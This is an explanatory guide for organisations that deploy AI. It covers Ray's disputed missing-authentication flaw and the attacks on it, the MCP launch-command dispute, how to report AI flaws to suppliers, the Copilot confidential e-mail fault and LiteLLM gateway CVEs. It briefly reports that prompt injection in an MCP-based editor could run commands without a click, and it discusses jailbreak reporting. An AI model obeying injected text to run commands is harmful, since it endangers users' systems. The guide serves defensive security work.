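Attackers exploited the vulnerability while the two sides still disagreed about it. Oligo Security found clusters on which intruders had installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. The clusters also held database passwords, private keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo dated the first mining program it noticed to 21 February 2024. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) gives September 2023 as the start of the campaign, but that date is less certain because Oligo inferred it from when an internet address connected with the attack began accepting connections.

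Oligo has shown that attackers broke into Ray clusters in 2024, but the number of victims is unclear. The headline of its report refers to thousands of compromised servers, while the text reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Oligo told the trade news site TechTarget that it had seen about 500 exposed internet addresses (*Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*). Censys, a firm that scans the internet, counted 315 affected hosts in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). One address can represent many machines, so these figures may be compatible, but they do not show that attackers broke into thousands of organisations.

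Anyscale told TechTarget that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This does not contradict Oligo's report, which was about people who ran the free version themselves. The clusters Anyscale hosts for paying customers already had authentication.

Oligo's November report *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which attackers used infected clusters to find and infect others. The attackers limited their mining programs to about 60% of a machine's processing capacity so that its owner would be less likely to notice. When GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, they moved to GitHub within days.

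Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. They say that "a portion" of these were vulnerable or already compromised, but give no total for compromised servers. They add that some were honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers. The growth in exposure is hard to measure because they compare the new figure with "a few thousand" in 2024, which implies a much larger increase than the tenfold one in their chart label.

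The news report *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) correctly gives the number of exposed servers as 230,000, but it advises readers to update to fixed versions. Lumelsky and Elbaz say there was no specific version to upgrade to. A deployer who followed the report's advice could install the newest release, assume the problem was fixed and still have an open cluster.

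Anyscale had a good argument that Ray should run on isolated clusters. A login cannot make it safe to give strangers access to a system that executes code, and these campaigns could not reach a properly isolated cluster. But many customers did not isolate their clusters, sometimes because they followed published examples. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for one common type of installation encouraged users to make the control panel reachable from other machines. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the Jobs API existed. Oligo gains from publicising such attacks because it sells protection against them, but Anyscale later moved towards Oligo's view of the design.

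### A rejected CVE and an accepted defect

On 21 November 2025, Anyscale announced that Ray could now require a *token*, here a secret shared by a cluster and everyone permitted to use it. Saglam (2025) described the lack of authentication as "a missing layer" in Ray's security in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Release 2.52 included token authentication, but it was off by default.

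Five days later VulnCheck, a security company authorised to assign CVE identifiers, published CVE-2025-34351 for this "insecure default configuration". VulnCheck withdrew the entry on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. According to the notice on NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability under the supplier's own security model and conflicted with the older, disputed entry for Ray.

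A disputed entry stays public and can include the supplier's objection. NVD keeps a rejected entry in its database but leaves it out of search results by default, so a deployer may never learn that anyone raised the issue. Neither reason for this rejection depended on any customer's network, so an open cluster running Ray 2.52 with authentication off was as dangerous on 3 December as a week earlier.

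The project did accept a report of another vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, which allowed a malicious website or advertisement to run code on the computer of a developer who was using Ray and opened the page in Firefox or Safari. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes the vulnerability to the long-standing decision not to require authentication. Release 2.52.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025).

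This vulnerability showed that Anyscale's assumption of a controlled network had to cover more than firewalls. A developer's laptop could be unreachable from the internet, as Anyscale recommended, and still be open to attack, because the developer's browser was inside the network and could pass on a request from outside.

Attackers later exploited CVE-2025-62593. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. OSV's entry links to the CISA listing, which supports the report. Federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, and the fix had by then been available for almost nine months.

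The listing covers the browser flaw, not the older, disputed vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. A deployer that moved to release 2.52 to meet the August deadline fixed the browser flaw, but unless it also turned on authentication, anyone who could reach the cluster could still submit jobs. The public assessments of the two vulnerabilities also differ. In the MITRE record for the older one, a CISA assessment dated 29 March 2024 rates exploitation as a proof of concept, meaning that someone has demonstrated an attack, although Oligo had reported real attacks that same week. A deployer that ranked its work by this rating would underestimate the disputed vulnerability.

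The missing authentication continued to cause defects that the project acknowledged. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes one in release 2.53 and earlier that let a malicious web page delete jobs or shut down part of a reachable Ray service. Release 2.54 fixed it.

Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026. According to newer guidance from Ray, release 2.59 turns authentication on by default for some single-machine clusters, and release 2.61 does so for all clusters. Customers can opt out. Before upgrading, they must give every machine the same token, or parts of the cluster will be unable to connect.

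Anyscale at first denied that the missing authentication check was a bug, but has since made authentication the default. Its advice about networks still matters because Ray's tokens do not expire, and anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can read them. The project warns customers not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption.

### The Model Context Protocol's local launch mechanism

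A similar dispute arose in April 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic still maintains the official software libraries that developers use to build on MCP.

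An application that uses MCP may need a helper program on the same machine, for instance to search local files. The application starts the helper by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can change the configuration can choose what the machine runs. This is harmless if only the machine's owner can change it. But some products let web users supply part of the configuration, or let text that a model reads influence it.

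OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a design flaw in Anthropic's libraries that developers inherit without knowing it. The company, which sells security software, says the flaw led to more than ten CVEs in other firms' products. Its table lists ten products but only nine different identifiers, because two products share one. OX lists three of the ten products as patched: LiteLLM (a gateway for language models) and the applications Bisheng and DocsGPT.

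OX has good evidence that the danger is real in some products. It ran commands on six live platforms, and nine of the eleven MCP directories it tested accepted a package it made to imitate a malicious one. In Windsurf, a code editor, prompt injection could run a command without the user clicking anything.

OX Security's estimates of total exposure are weaker. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and more than 7,000 servers are publicly accessible. It also cites more than 150 million downloads, but one organisation can download a library many times, and using the library does not mean that outsiders can influence the launch command. A deployer cannot tell from these totals whether its own application is at risk.

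OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol's design. Anthropic reportedly declined, called the behaviour expected and said that developers were responsible for checking input before it reached the launch command. This account of Anthropic's position comes from OX, its opponent in the dispute, and Tom's Hardware largely repeats it.

Serious arguments support the position attributed to Anthropic. A mechanism for starting local programs has to run commands, and the protocol's maintainers cannot know which commands each application needs. A software developer who commented on the Tom's Hardware article added that restricting the launch command would achieve little against a malicious plug-in. An attacker who wrote the helper program could put the harmful code in it and have an ordinary-looking command start it. On this view, the directories should check what they distribute,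 and application developers should stop strangers from changing the configuration.

The case for OX Security's position is that developers of many products made much the same mistake. A supplier that can foresee such a mistake can make it harder to make, and a change in the official libraries could reach more products than dozens of separate repairs. OX proposed that the libraries run only programs declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list. But OX itself got around such a list in a product called Upsonic, so an approved list would probably prevent some careless designs without stopping a determined attacker.

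Both positions can be partly right, because the launch mechanism can be working as intended while a product that lets strangers control it has a defect. The makers of the patched products evidently accepted that theirs had one. A deployer can check its products for CVEs, but an assistant that its own developers built on MCP will not be in any public catalogue, so those developers have to look for the same mistake in their code.

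### Testing the supplier's assumptions

A deployer can assess the risk without deciding who is right. It can record the supplier's position, test whether the assumptions behind that position hold in its own deployment, and base its assessment on the result.

The supplier case, which is the deployer's record of the problem, should quote the supplier's response and give its date and the version it refers to. Anyscale's position changed over three years, and recording only "not a vulnerability" would have left out that the answer applied to clusters on closed networks. The deployer can then restate the supplier's position as a condition to test. For Ray, the condition is that only trusted people and machines can send requests to the cluster, and for an application that uses MCP, that only trusted people can choose which programs the application starts.

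A network diagram is not enough to test the first condition, so the deployer can try to connect to the cluster from outside the company and from an ordinary office computer. It should also review the firewall rules and find out who can submit jobs. For MCP, the deployer's developers can trace everything that can alter the launch settings, including web forms, plug-ins and text that the model reads. None of these checks requires attacking the system.

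Suppliers sometimes provide tools for checking whether a system is exposed. In March 2024, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* introduced a program that lists the network ports a Ray cluster uses and has an outside server try to connect to them. Anyscale acknowledged that the program can miss an exposed cluster if the customer's network directs outside traffic to Ray through a different port. It can also give a warning when the reachable service is not Ray or already requires a login. A deployer should therefore compare the result with its own firewall rules.

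Suppose two companies run the same version of Ray without authentication. One uses it for public test data on an isolated network that only a small team can reach. The other runs it on a cluster that anyone on the internet can reach and that stores the password to its customer database. The CVE score is 9.8 for both, but the first company can reasonably accept Anyscale's position for now. The second has a critical vulnerability, whatever Anyscale or the CVE Program calls it, and should cut off outside access at once.

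Blocking access will not remove an intruder who is already there, so the second company also has to look for unfamiliar programs and accounts on the cluster and replace any passwords or keys that an attacker could have copied. Since the supplier may never issue a fix, the company should plan to keep the restriction permanently. It can keep pressing the supplier for a safer default after closing the cluster to outsiders, which answers the objection some people raise that such local measures let suppliers leave unsafe designs in place.

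Sometimes a deployer cannot test an assumption behind the supplier's denial, most often because the service is hosted and only the supplier can inspect its internal network. The deployer can ask for evidence, such as an independent test report. Until it has some, it should assess the risk as if the assumption might be false, and be more cautious about connecting sensitive data to the service.

A successful test shows only that the condition was true at the time. A new firewall rule can open a cluster that was closed last month, and a new plug-in can change who controls an application's launch settings. The deployer should repeat the test after changes like these and when researchers find a new way around the supplier's assumption. A team that had checked only whether its Ray clusters were reachable from the internet would have had to test again in November 2025, when the browser flaw became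 public.

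## Reporting to the supplier and keeping the case record

A supplier case begins when someone at the deploying organisation has reason to suspect a vulnerability in a supplied component, whether or not the supplier later agrees. Suppose on Monday 2 March an employee asks the e-mail assistant for a reply to one customer and finds two sentences from another customer's letter in the draft. The company should open a case that day, before it knows whether the cause is the model, the gateway, the connector or its own code.

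### Preserving evidence and removing private data

The company should save its evidence before a change to the hosted model makes the leak impossible to reproduce. It needs the draft, both letters, the exact time and time zone, the user's account, the model name and settings, and the gateway's log of the request. It should also copy any logs that its systems will soon delete. It should keep the originals in a folder that few people can open, with a note of who collected each item and when.

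The company should send the supplier a cleaned copy. Staff can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer A", so that the supplier can still follow which text came from which letter. They should leave in the time and any request number so that the supplier can find the request in its logs. They must remove passwords, keys and access tokens. The company must also revoke any working key that the assistant has already shown to the wrong person.

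Reproducing the leak with two invented letters is better still, because the report then contains no customer data and the supplier can run the same test itself.

Some evidence, mainly sexual imagery of children, is illegal to keep or send whatever the reporter's purpose. This includes images generated by a model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, found that few reporting systems give any guidance on such material. A deployer that comes across it should not attach it to a report, and should ask the responsible authority or a lawyer what to do with it.

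### What to tell the supplier, and by when to expect an answer

The report should begin with what happened, what should have happened and how often the problem occurs. For example, "In 3 of 20 attempts, each in a new session, the draft for Customer A contained text from Customer B's letter" is more useful to the supplier than "the assistant sometimes leaks data". At that rate, a supplier that makes five attempts has about a 44% chance of not seeing the problem, so the company would have good reason to question a reply that the supplier "could not reproduce" it. The company can add its theory about the cause, but should label it as a theory.

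Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, since local law can matter. The access route matters because the same model may be available through a website, an API and other firms' products. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so the deployer should include them even if the form doesn't require them. The deployer should also say whether anyone has made the flaw public or is about to. Recipients consider this critical for deciding how urgently to act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms in the study included a question about it.

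A report that ends with "please investigate" often gets a vague answer. Specific questions are harder to avoid:

- Can you reproduce the problem, and if so, in which versions or services?
- When did it start?
- Do your logs show that anyone else received our data?
- Which setting or permission can we change now to reduce the risk?
- Does the problem come from a component that another firm supplies, and have you told that firm?
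- How will we know that a fix has reached our account?

Each report also needs dates for the supplier's replies. CISA suggests acknowledging reports within two to three business days, so the company could expect an acknowledgement by Thursday 5 March. It might ask for answers about reproduction and interim measures by 9 March. If that date passes without answers, the case owner contacts the supplier's named security contact and the manager responsible for the contract. If there is still no useful answer by 16 March, the company goes to an outside coordinator.

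These intervals are only examples. If customers' letters are still leaking, the company should telephone the supplier the same day and escalate within hours. Any statutory deadline for notifying a regulator is separate and keeps running while the supplier considers its reply.

### Why AI flaws are harder to report

If the contract names a security contact, that is normally the best place to start. Otherwise, the deployer may have to choose between channels, because AI developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers had difficulty telling which to use. OpenAI has one form for reporting content and another for vulnerabilities, and some problems fit both. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three and directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

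Reporting is difficult partly because AI reports cover more than software vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues use *flaw* for any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw in this sense does not need an attacker. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user has a flaw, but a security team may reject the report because nobody has broken into a system.

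Jailbreaks do not clearly belong to any of these channels. Longpre and colleagues argue that confusing channels contribute to a poor reporting culture, in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. This is plausible, especially since Piao and colleagues found that few suppliers' policies accept jailbreak reports. However, neither study measured how many people would have reported privately if the channel had been clearer, and some may prefer the publicity.

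A deployer can often keep a supplier from dismissing a report as a jailbreak outside its programme by describing the harm first. For example, "the assistant sent a confidential letter to an outsider" is harder to dismiss than "the model ignored its instructions", even if the same trick caused both.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to the reporting system: standard flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. These proposals had not been tested, so the paper could not show whether they would lead to faster repairs.

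The FLARE-AI study addressed standard reports and their shared distribution. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

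The FLARE-AI website produces reports that both people and software can read. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Early in the form, the reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it with bad intent, and the answers determine which other questions appear. The reporter can download the report without leaving a copy on the website, or choose who receives it.

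Security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems they encountered. The team has not yet tested whether the form increases the number of reports, speeds up their assessment or improves coordination. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe. The team included staff of Google, Hugging Face and CERT/CC, which gave it practical knowledge of what recipients want but also meant that likely recipients helped design the form. The legal protection that the 2025 proposals called for is still up to suppliers and lawmakers.

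A deployer can already use the website to prepare a report and then send it through its supplier's contractual security channel. It needs to choose any other recipients carefully, because many of the systems in the study allow public disclosure. Reporting an unrepaired flaw to a public database could reveal it to attackers.

### Other suppliers, coordinators and confidentiality

The deployer's direct supplier may not be able to repair the flaw itself. If the e-mail company's connector includes a library from another firm, the company should ask the connector's supplier to report the problem to that firm and confirm the date of the report. If the supplier refuses or does not answer, the company can contact the other firm directly. The company should write its own account of the problem rather than forward the supplier's reply, which may contain confidential information.

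An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when a supplier does not respond, when the deployer cannot identify the responsible firm, or when several suppliers may have the same flaw. In the last case it makes sense to involve the coordinator early, because a single customer is unlikely to know every firm that needs a warning. According to Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC's form accepts reports about any supplier's system and allows anonymity, but it has 13 required fields, more than twice as many as FLARE-AI. A deployer with an up-to-date case record will already have most of the answers.

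Coordination between AI suppliers is still at an early stage. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security specialists did. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread when one firm adapts another's model or calls it through an API. A deployer most needs a coordinator in these cases, but it should not assume that a report to one will reach every affected firm.

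Before details of the flaw are published, the deployer should share them only with people who need them to investigate or protect the organisation. It should also agree with the supplier on what would bring the publication date forward, such as evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. It can tell staff that the connector is unavailable for security reasons without explaining how someone could misuse it.

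The organisation should restrict who can read the case record and prevent its AI assistants from accessing it, particularly those that are the subject of an open case. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and a company's list of open cases is a small version of such a collection.

### The fields of the case record

The record lets someone who was not involved at the start take over the case. It can be a form in the company's ticketing system or a page in a shared document, as long as it has the following fields.

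| Field | What the deployer enters |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Its own case number, the supplier's ticket or advisory number, and any CVE identifier |
| Owner | One named person who follows up replies and keeps the record current, and a deputy |
| Source | Who first raised the problem, when and how |
| Component and configuration | Supplier, product, version or date of use, and relevant settings |
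| Affected uses and data | Which teams and tasks rely on the component, and what information it can reach |
| Evidence | What the deployer collected, who collected it and where the originals are |
| Supplier statements | The supplier's own words, with the date and channel of each statement |
| Local severity | The deployer's own rating and the reason for it |
| Interim mitigations | Each measure, the person responsible for it and the date of its next review |
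| Fix claimed | When the supplier announced a fix, what it said and which customers the fix had reached |
| Fix verified | Who tested the fix in the deployer's own environment, when, how and with what result |
| Residual risk | What could still go wrong, and who accepted that risk |
| Notifications | Which regulators, customers and contractors the deployer informed and when, or why it informed nobody |
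| Closure | The date, the reason, who approved it and what would reopen the case |

Staff who lack an answer should write "unknown" and the date they asked for it, because a blank could mean that nobody asked, that the supplier refused to answer or that the question does not apply. Reporters who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, which pushes people to guess. "Unknown" is also different from "none". If the supplier has checked its logs and found no unauthorised access, the deployer can quote that finding, but if the supplier has not replied, the answer is still "unknown".

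Local severity has its own field because it can differ from the supplier's score. It can also change during the case, so the record should keep earlier ratings to show later readers why the company acted as it did.

The deployer also records the *state* of the case. A case starts as "open" and becomes "supplier says fixed" when the supplier announces a repair. It becomes "deployer has verified" only after the deployer has tested the repair in its own environment and found that it works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise argues that organisations should track the problems they find in AI systems until they have checked that the fixes do not cause new ones.

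The supplier's announcement of a fix and the deployer's verification of it can be days or weeks apart. The supplier may have repaired its main service but not yet the servers that handle a particular customer's requests, or it may have repaired a different fault with similar symptoms. If the deployer removes its interim mitigations as soon as the supplier announces a fix, it may expose its data again. It should therefore normally keep them in place until it has verified the fix. If the deployer's test fails, it reopens the case and sends the supplier the result.

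Sometimes a deployer cannot test a repair, for instance because the fault was inside a hosted service and had no visible effect. A named person may then accept the remaining risk and close the case, but the case record should still show the last state as "supplier says fixed".

### The Copilot confidential e-mail fault

A fault in early 2026 in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows how much of a case record a customer could complete. Customers can label an e-mail as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from using material with that label. The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, caused Copilot Chat to summarise labelled e-mails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies.

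It is unclear when the fault began. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported it on 21 January. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's log of alerts, found that Microsoft first gave 21 January as the start date about a week after its initial notice. The site could not establish whether that was the date of the first reports or of an update that broke the protection. A customer should therefore record 21 January as the earliest known date, since the fault may be older.

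Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. It had identified an error in its code and begun to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. Its first alert referred only to Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and did not mention confidentiality labels or DLP policies. An administrator who read it quickly might have taken it for a complaint about poor summaries. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it about two weeks later.

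The fix reached customers in stages. On 10 February Microsoft wrote that the fix was still rolling out and promised another update on 24 February. On 18 February Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users, and a day later it was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining systems. The first sentence of The Stack's article says Microsoft believed it had fully remediated the fault, but in the update quoted there, Microsoft said only that it expected to have done so by its next update. A customer relying on that first sentence could have recorded the fix as complete too early.

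By 20 February, Microsoft had told journalists that it had deployed a "configuration update" for enterprise customers worldwide (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). It is unclear whether this was the patch it had begun deploying on 3 February or an additional change.

The Office 365 IT Pros article describes a test that its author, an administrator, ran himself. He sent an e-mail about an invented project, labelled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. This is good evidence that the policy worked for that message in his organisation. But he already had the fix, so he could not compare the result with the faulty behaviour, and he describes no test of an unsent draft. Another customer could use the same method but would need to run the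 test in its own organisation.

Customers had few other ways to notice the fault. VentureBeat reports that no security tool flagged it, because the failure occurred inside Microsoft's own systems. It also reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) logged the fault as INC46740412. According to Shrivastava, who cites the BBC, the NHS said that any e-mails Copilot had processed stayed with their authors and that patient data had not been exposed. The public accounts do not show whether the NHS restricted Copilot or tested the fix.

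In large organisations, a case often passes through an internal reporting chain before it reaches the supplier. Under an archived incident procedure for NHSmail, the health service's e-mail system, a helpdesk agent records a caller's problem and passes it to a specialist team if the agent cannot solve it. The helpdesk may then ask the caller further questions. In such organisations, the case record should include both the internal ticket and the supplier's case number so that staff can connect the two.

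The severity of the fault depends on why a customer labelled its e-mails. Microsoft told The Stack that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts this but calls it irrelevant, because the policies had not authorised Copilot to process the messages. A company that used labels mainly to keep e-mails from other employees may have suffered little harm. A law firm that had promised a client to keep its documents away from AI tools would have broken that promise even if only the lawyer who wrote the e-mail saw the summary.

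Although the bug was limited to two folders, Copilot may also have read text from incoming mail, because a sent reply often includes the message it answers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out. A customer assessing the damage would need to consider what other people had written to its staff.

Some risk remained after the repair because the labels had never covered every use of Copilot. *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails*, a blog post, quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that labelled content excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios". In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice first published on 19 February, Microsoft announced that DLP policies would cover Word, Excel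 and PowerPoint files wherever customers stored them. It later scheduled the change to begin in mid-April. The change widened the protection for files and was not a fix for the e-mail fault.

Microsoft did not disclose several important facts. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omitted when the defect entered the service, how many organisations it affected and how many e-mails Copilot processed. Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left customers' organisations or reached the wrong people inside them. Its later statement about authorised access addresses part of this, but Microsoft did not explain how it had checked.

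Other public summaries cannot fill these gaps. The OECD incident monitor entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), states that the fault led to privacy breaches, but its summary is marked as AI-generated and not an official view. A customer can cite the entry as an outside reference, but should not treat it as proof that a breach occurred.

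The record below uses public information only. Each customer would have to complete the fields that depend on its own systems.

| Field | Entry for the Copilot fault |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Microsoft: CW1226324. NHS: INC46740412. CVE identifier: unknown |
| Owner | Unknown; each customer names its own |
| Source | Customer reports, which Office 365 IT Pros dates to 21 January 2026 |
| Component and configuration | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with a DLP policy meant to exclude labelled e-mails. Service version: unknown |
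| Affected uses and data | Summaries of labelled e-mails in Sent Items and Drafts. Number of organisations and e-mails: unknown |
| Evidence | Microsoft's notices and one administrator's test after the fix. A customer's own logs: unknown |
| Supplier statements | 3 February: code error identified. 10 February: fix rolling out. 19 February: fix still reaching some systems. By 20 February: configuration update deployed worldwide |
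| Local severity | Unknown; depends on what the customer labelled and why |
| Interim mitigations | Unknown, including whether Microsoft recommended any |
| Fix claimed | Rollout began on 3 February. Date of completion for all customers: unknown |
| Fix verified | One administrator's organisation, for one sent message. Other customers: unknown until they test |
| Residual risk | Copilot can still use labelled content in some other settings. What happened to summaries it had already produced: unknown |
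| Notifications | Microsoft contacted some affected users from 18 February. Notices from customers to regulators: unknown |
| Closure | Unknown, including whether Microsoft issued a final notice or a post-incident report |

On this evidence, a customer that had not run its own test should have left the case marked "supplier says fixed". It should also have kept asking Microsoft when the defect entered the service, because without that date it could not tell how far back to search its Copilot logs for summaries of confidential e-mails.

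## Establishing which versions are affected

An advisory usually states which versions have a vulnerability, and the deployer has to work out whether it runs one of them. For installed software, this may take a minute. Copilot Chat customers could not make this check because Microsoft's notices gave no service version. An *affected version* may therefore be a numbered release, or it may be a model snapshot or the state of a service at a particular time, together with any configuration that the vulnerability depends on.

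### What "version" means for each kind of component

A software package's release number, such as 1.83.9, normally identifies one set of files. But someone can alter the files and keep the number, so the deployer should also record a *file hash*, a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash.

Downloaded *weights*, the trained numbers in a model file, may have no release number. People often republish a popular model in smaller or retrained forms under almost the same name, so the best identifier is a hash of the files the deployer loads. The deployer should also record the version of the software that loads them, since the flaw may be in that software.

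Suppliers of hosted models commonly let customers call a model by either a snapshot name or an alias. A *snapshot* is one fixed edition of a model, often with a date in its name. An *alias* is a general name that the supplier can point to a newer snapshot at any time. In 2024, for example, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4o from a snapshot dated May to one dated August. A company that called the alias then got a different model without changing its own code.

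If the e-mail company's logs give only an alias for the model involved in the leak of 2 March, and the supplier then points that alias to another model, the company's later tests will run on the wrong one. Some APIs return the name of the snapshot that answered each request, and the company should save it. If the company doesn't have that name, the supplier may be able to look it up from the exact time of the request.

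A dated snapshot is more precise, but it keeps only the model constant. The supplier can still change the filters around it or the software that runs it. Suppliers also retire old snapshots, and a deployer can't reproduce a fault on a retired one. The deployer should note any announced retirement date and finish its tests before then.

An assistant built into office software may have no visible version. In a webcast reported by SC Media, Joshua Marpet and Demi Ben-Ari described how a supplier can pass its annual security assessment and then add AI functions months later in a routine update. Ben-Ari recommends a new assessment whenever features, permissions or connections change. His company, Panorays, sells supplier-risk software, but the advice is sound when a product's visible features may be the customer's only sign of a change.

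| Component | Main identifier | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Release number and file hash | Source, installation date, versions of the libraries it uses, security settings |
| Downloaded weights | File hashes | Model name and source, version of the loading software, system prompt, tools, data sources, safety settings |
| Dated snapshot | Full model identifier | Region, date and time of observation, system prompt, tools, data sources, safety settings |
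| Moving alias | The alias, and the snapshot named in the response if there is one | The same details as for a dated snapshot, recorded again for each observation |
| Assistant without a visible version | Product name, with the date and time of observation | Region, account type, visible features, connected tools and data sources, safety settings, supplier notices |

The record should include the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model, because a fault may appear only with certain instructions, tools or data. A fault can also arise from two components together. The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, traced one to a poorly documented change in how new Claude models used system messages, and accepted that the gateway should handle such changes. A customer that had recorded only the gateway's release number could not have explained why a working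 system had started to fail.

### Two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets applications reach models from many suppliers through one interface, and it stores the API keys for all of them. On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published an analysis of two vulnerabilities in it. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that CVE-2026-35029 allowed any user, even one with read-only access, to change the gateway's configuration. That user could then read files on the server, replace an administrator's password or run code. CVE-2026-59823 allowed a user to redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another server, which would receive the model supplier's key.

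Version 1.83.0 fixed the configuration flaw, CVE-2026-35029, according to the project's own *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026). Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* correctly gives 1.83.0 as the fix for this flaw and 1.83.9, released on 17 April, as the fix for the redirection flaw. Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* report that both flaws affect every version before 1.83.9, which is too broad for the configuration flaw.

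A gateway running 1.83.7 therefore has only the redirection flaw. The simpler range was adequate as upgrade advice because 1.83.9 includes both fixes. But it could mislead a company investigating its past exposure into searching weeks of logs for misuse of a flaw it had already removed.

Müller, who found the configuration flaw, gives a third range in his advisory, *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*. He lists versions up to and including 1.83.0 as vulnerable, but gives a test build of 1.83.0 as the fix. He tested only 1.81.12, so he did not confirm the upper limit. He dates the patch to 1 April, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced that 1.83.0 was available on 30 March. The project's range is probably right, since its developers know what they put in each release, but the dates leave some doubt about 1.83.0. A deployer on that release has to upgrade for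 the redirection flaw anyway, which avoids the question.

The evidence that 1.83.9 fixed the redirection flaw is weaker, because it comes from Check Point through press reports. The release notes for LiteLLM 1.84.0 describe a further protection that removes stored credentials from redirected requests, but do not mention the CVE. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a later vulnerability of the same kind, in which incomplete checks again let users obtain stored keys. LiteLLM fixed it in 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

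Those two numbers belong to separate *release lines*, which are series of releases that the developers maintain in parallel. Version 1.90.0 is higher than 1.88.6 but may still lack the fix. The deployer has to compare its version with the fixed release in the same line.

A company that upgraded to 1.83.9 and stopped there would still have several known vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Fixed in | Does 1.83.9 have it? |
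|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029, configuration changes by ordinary users | 1.83.0 | No |
| CVE-2026-42208, access to the gateway's database | 1.83.7 | No; it affected only 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 |
| CVE-2026-42271, commands run by ordinary users | 1.83.7 | No |
| CVE-2026-59823, redirected requests | 1.83.9 | No, according to Check Point |
| Three linked flaws found by Obsidian Security | 1.83.14-stable | Yes |
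| CVE-2026-59822, a failure to check who is making a request | 1.84.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-48710, a way around the login | 1.84.0, with later hardening on several release lines | Yes, in some configurations |
| CVE-2026-84377, incomplete checks on redirected requests | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 | Probably |

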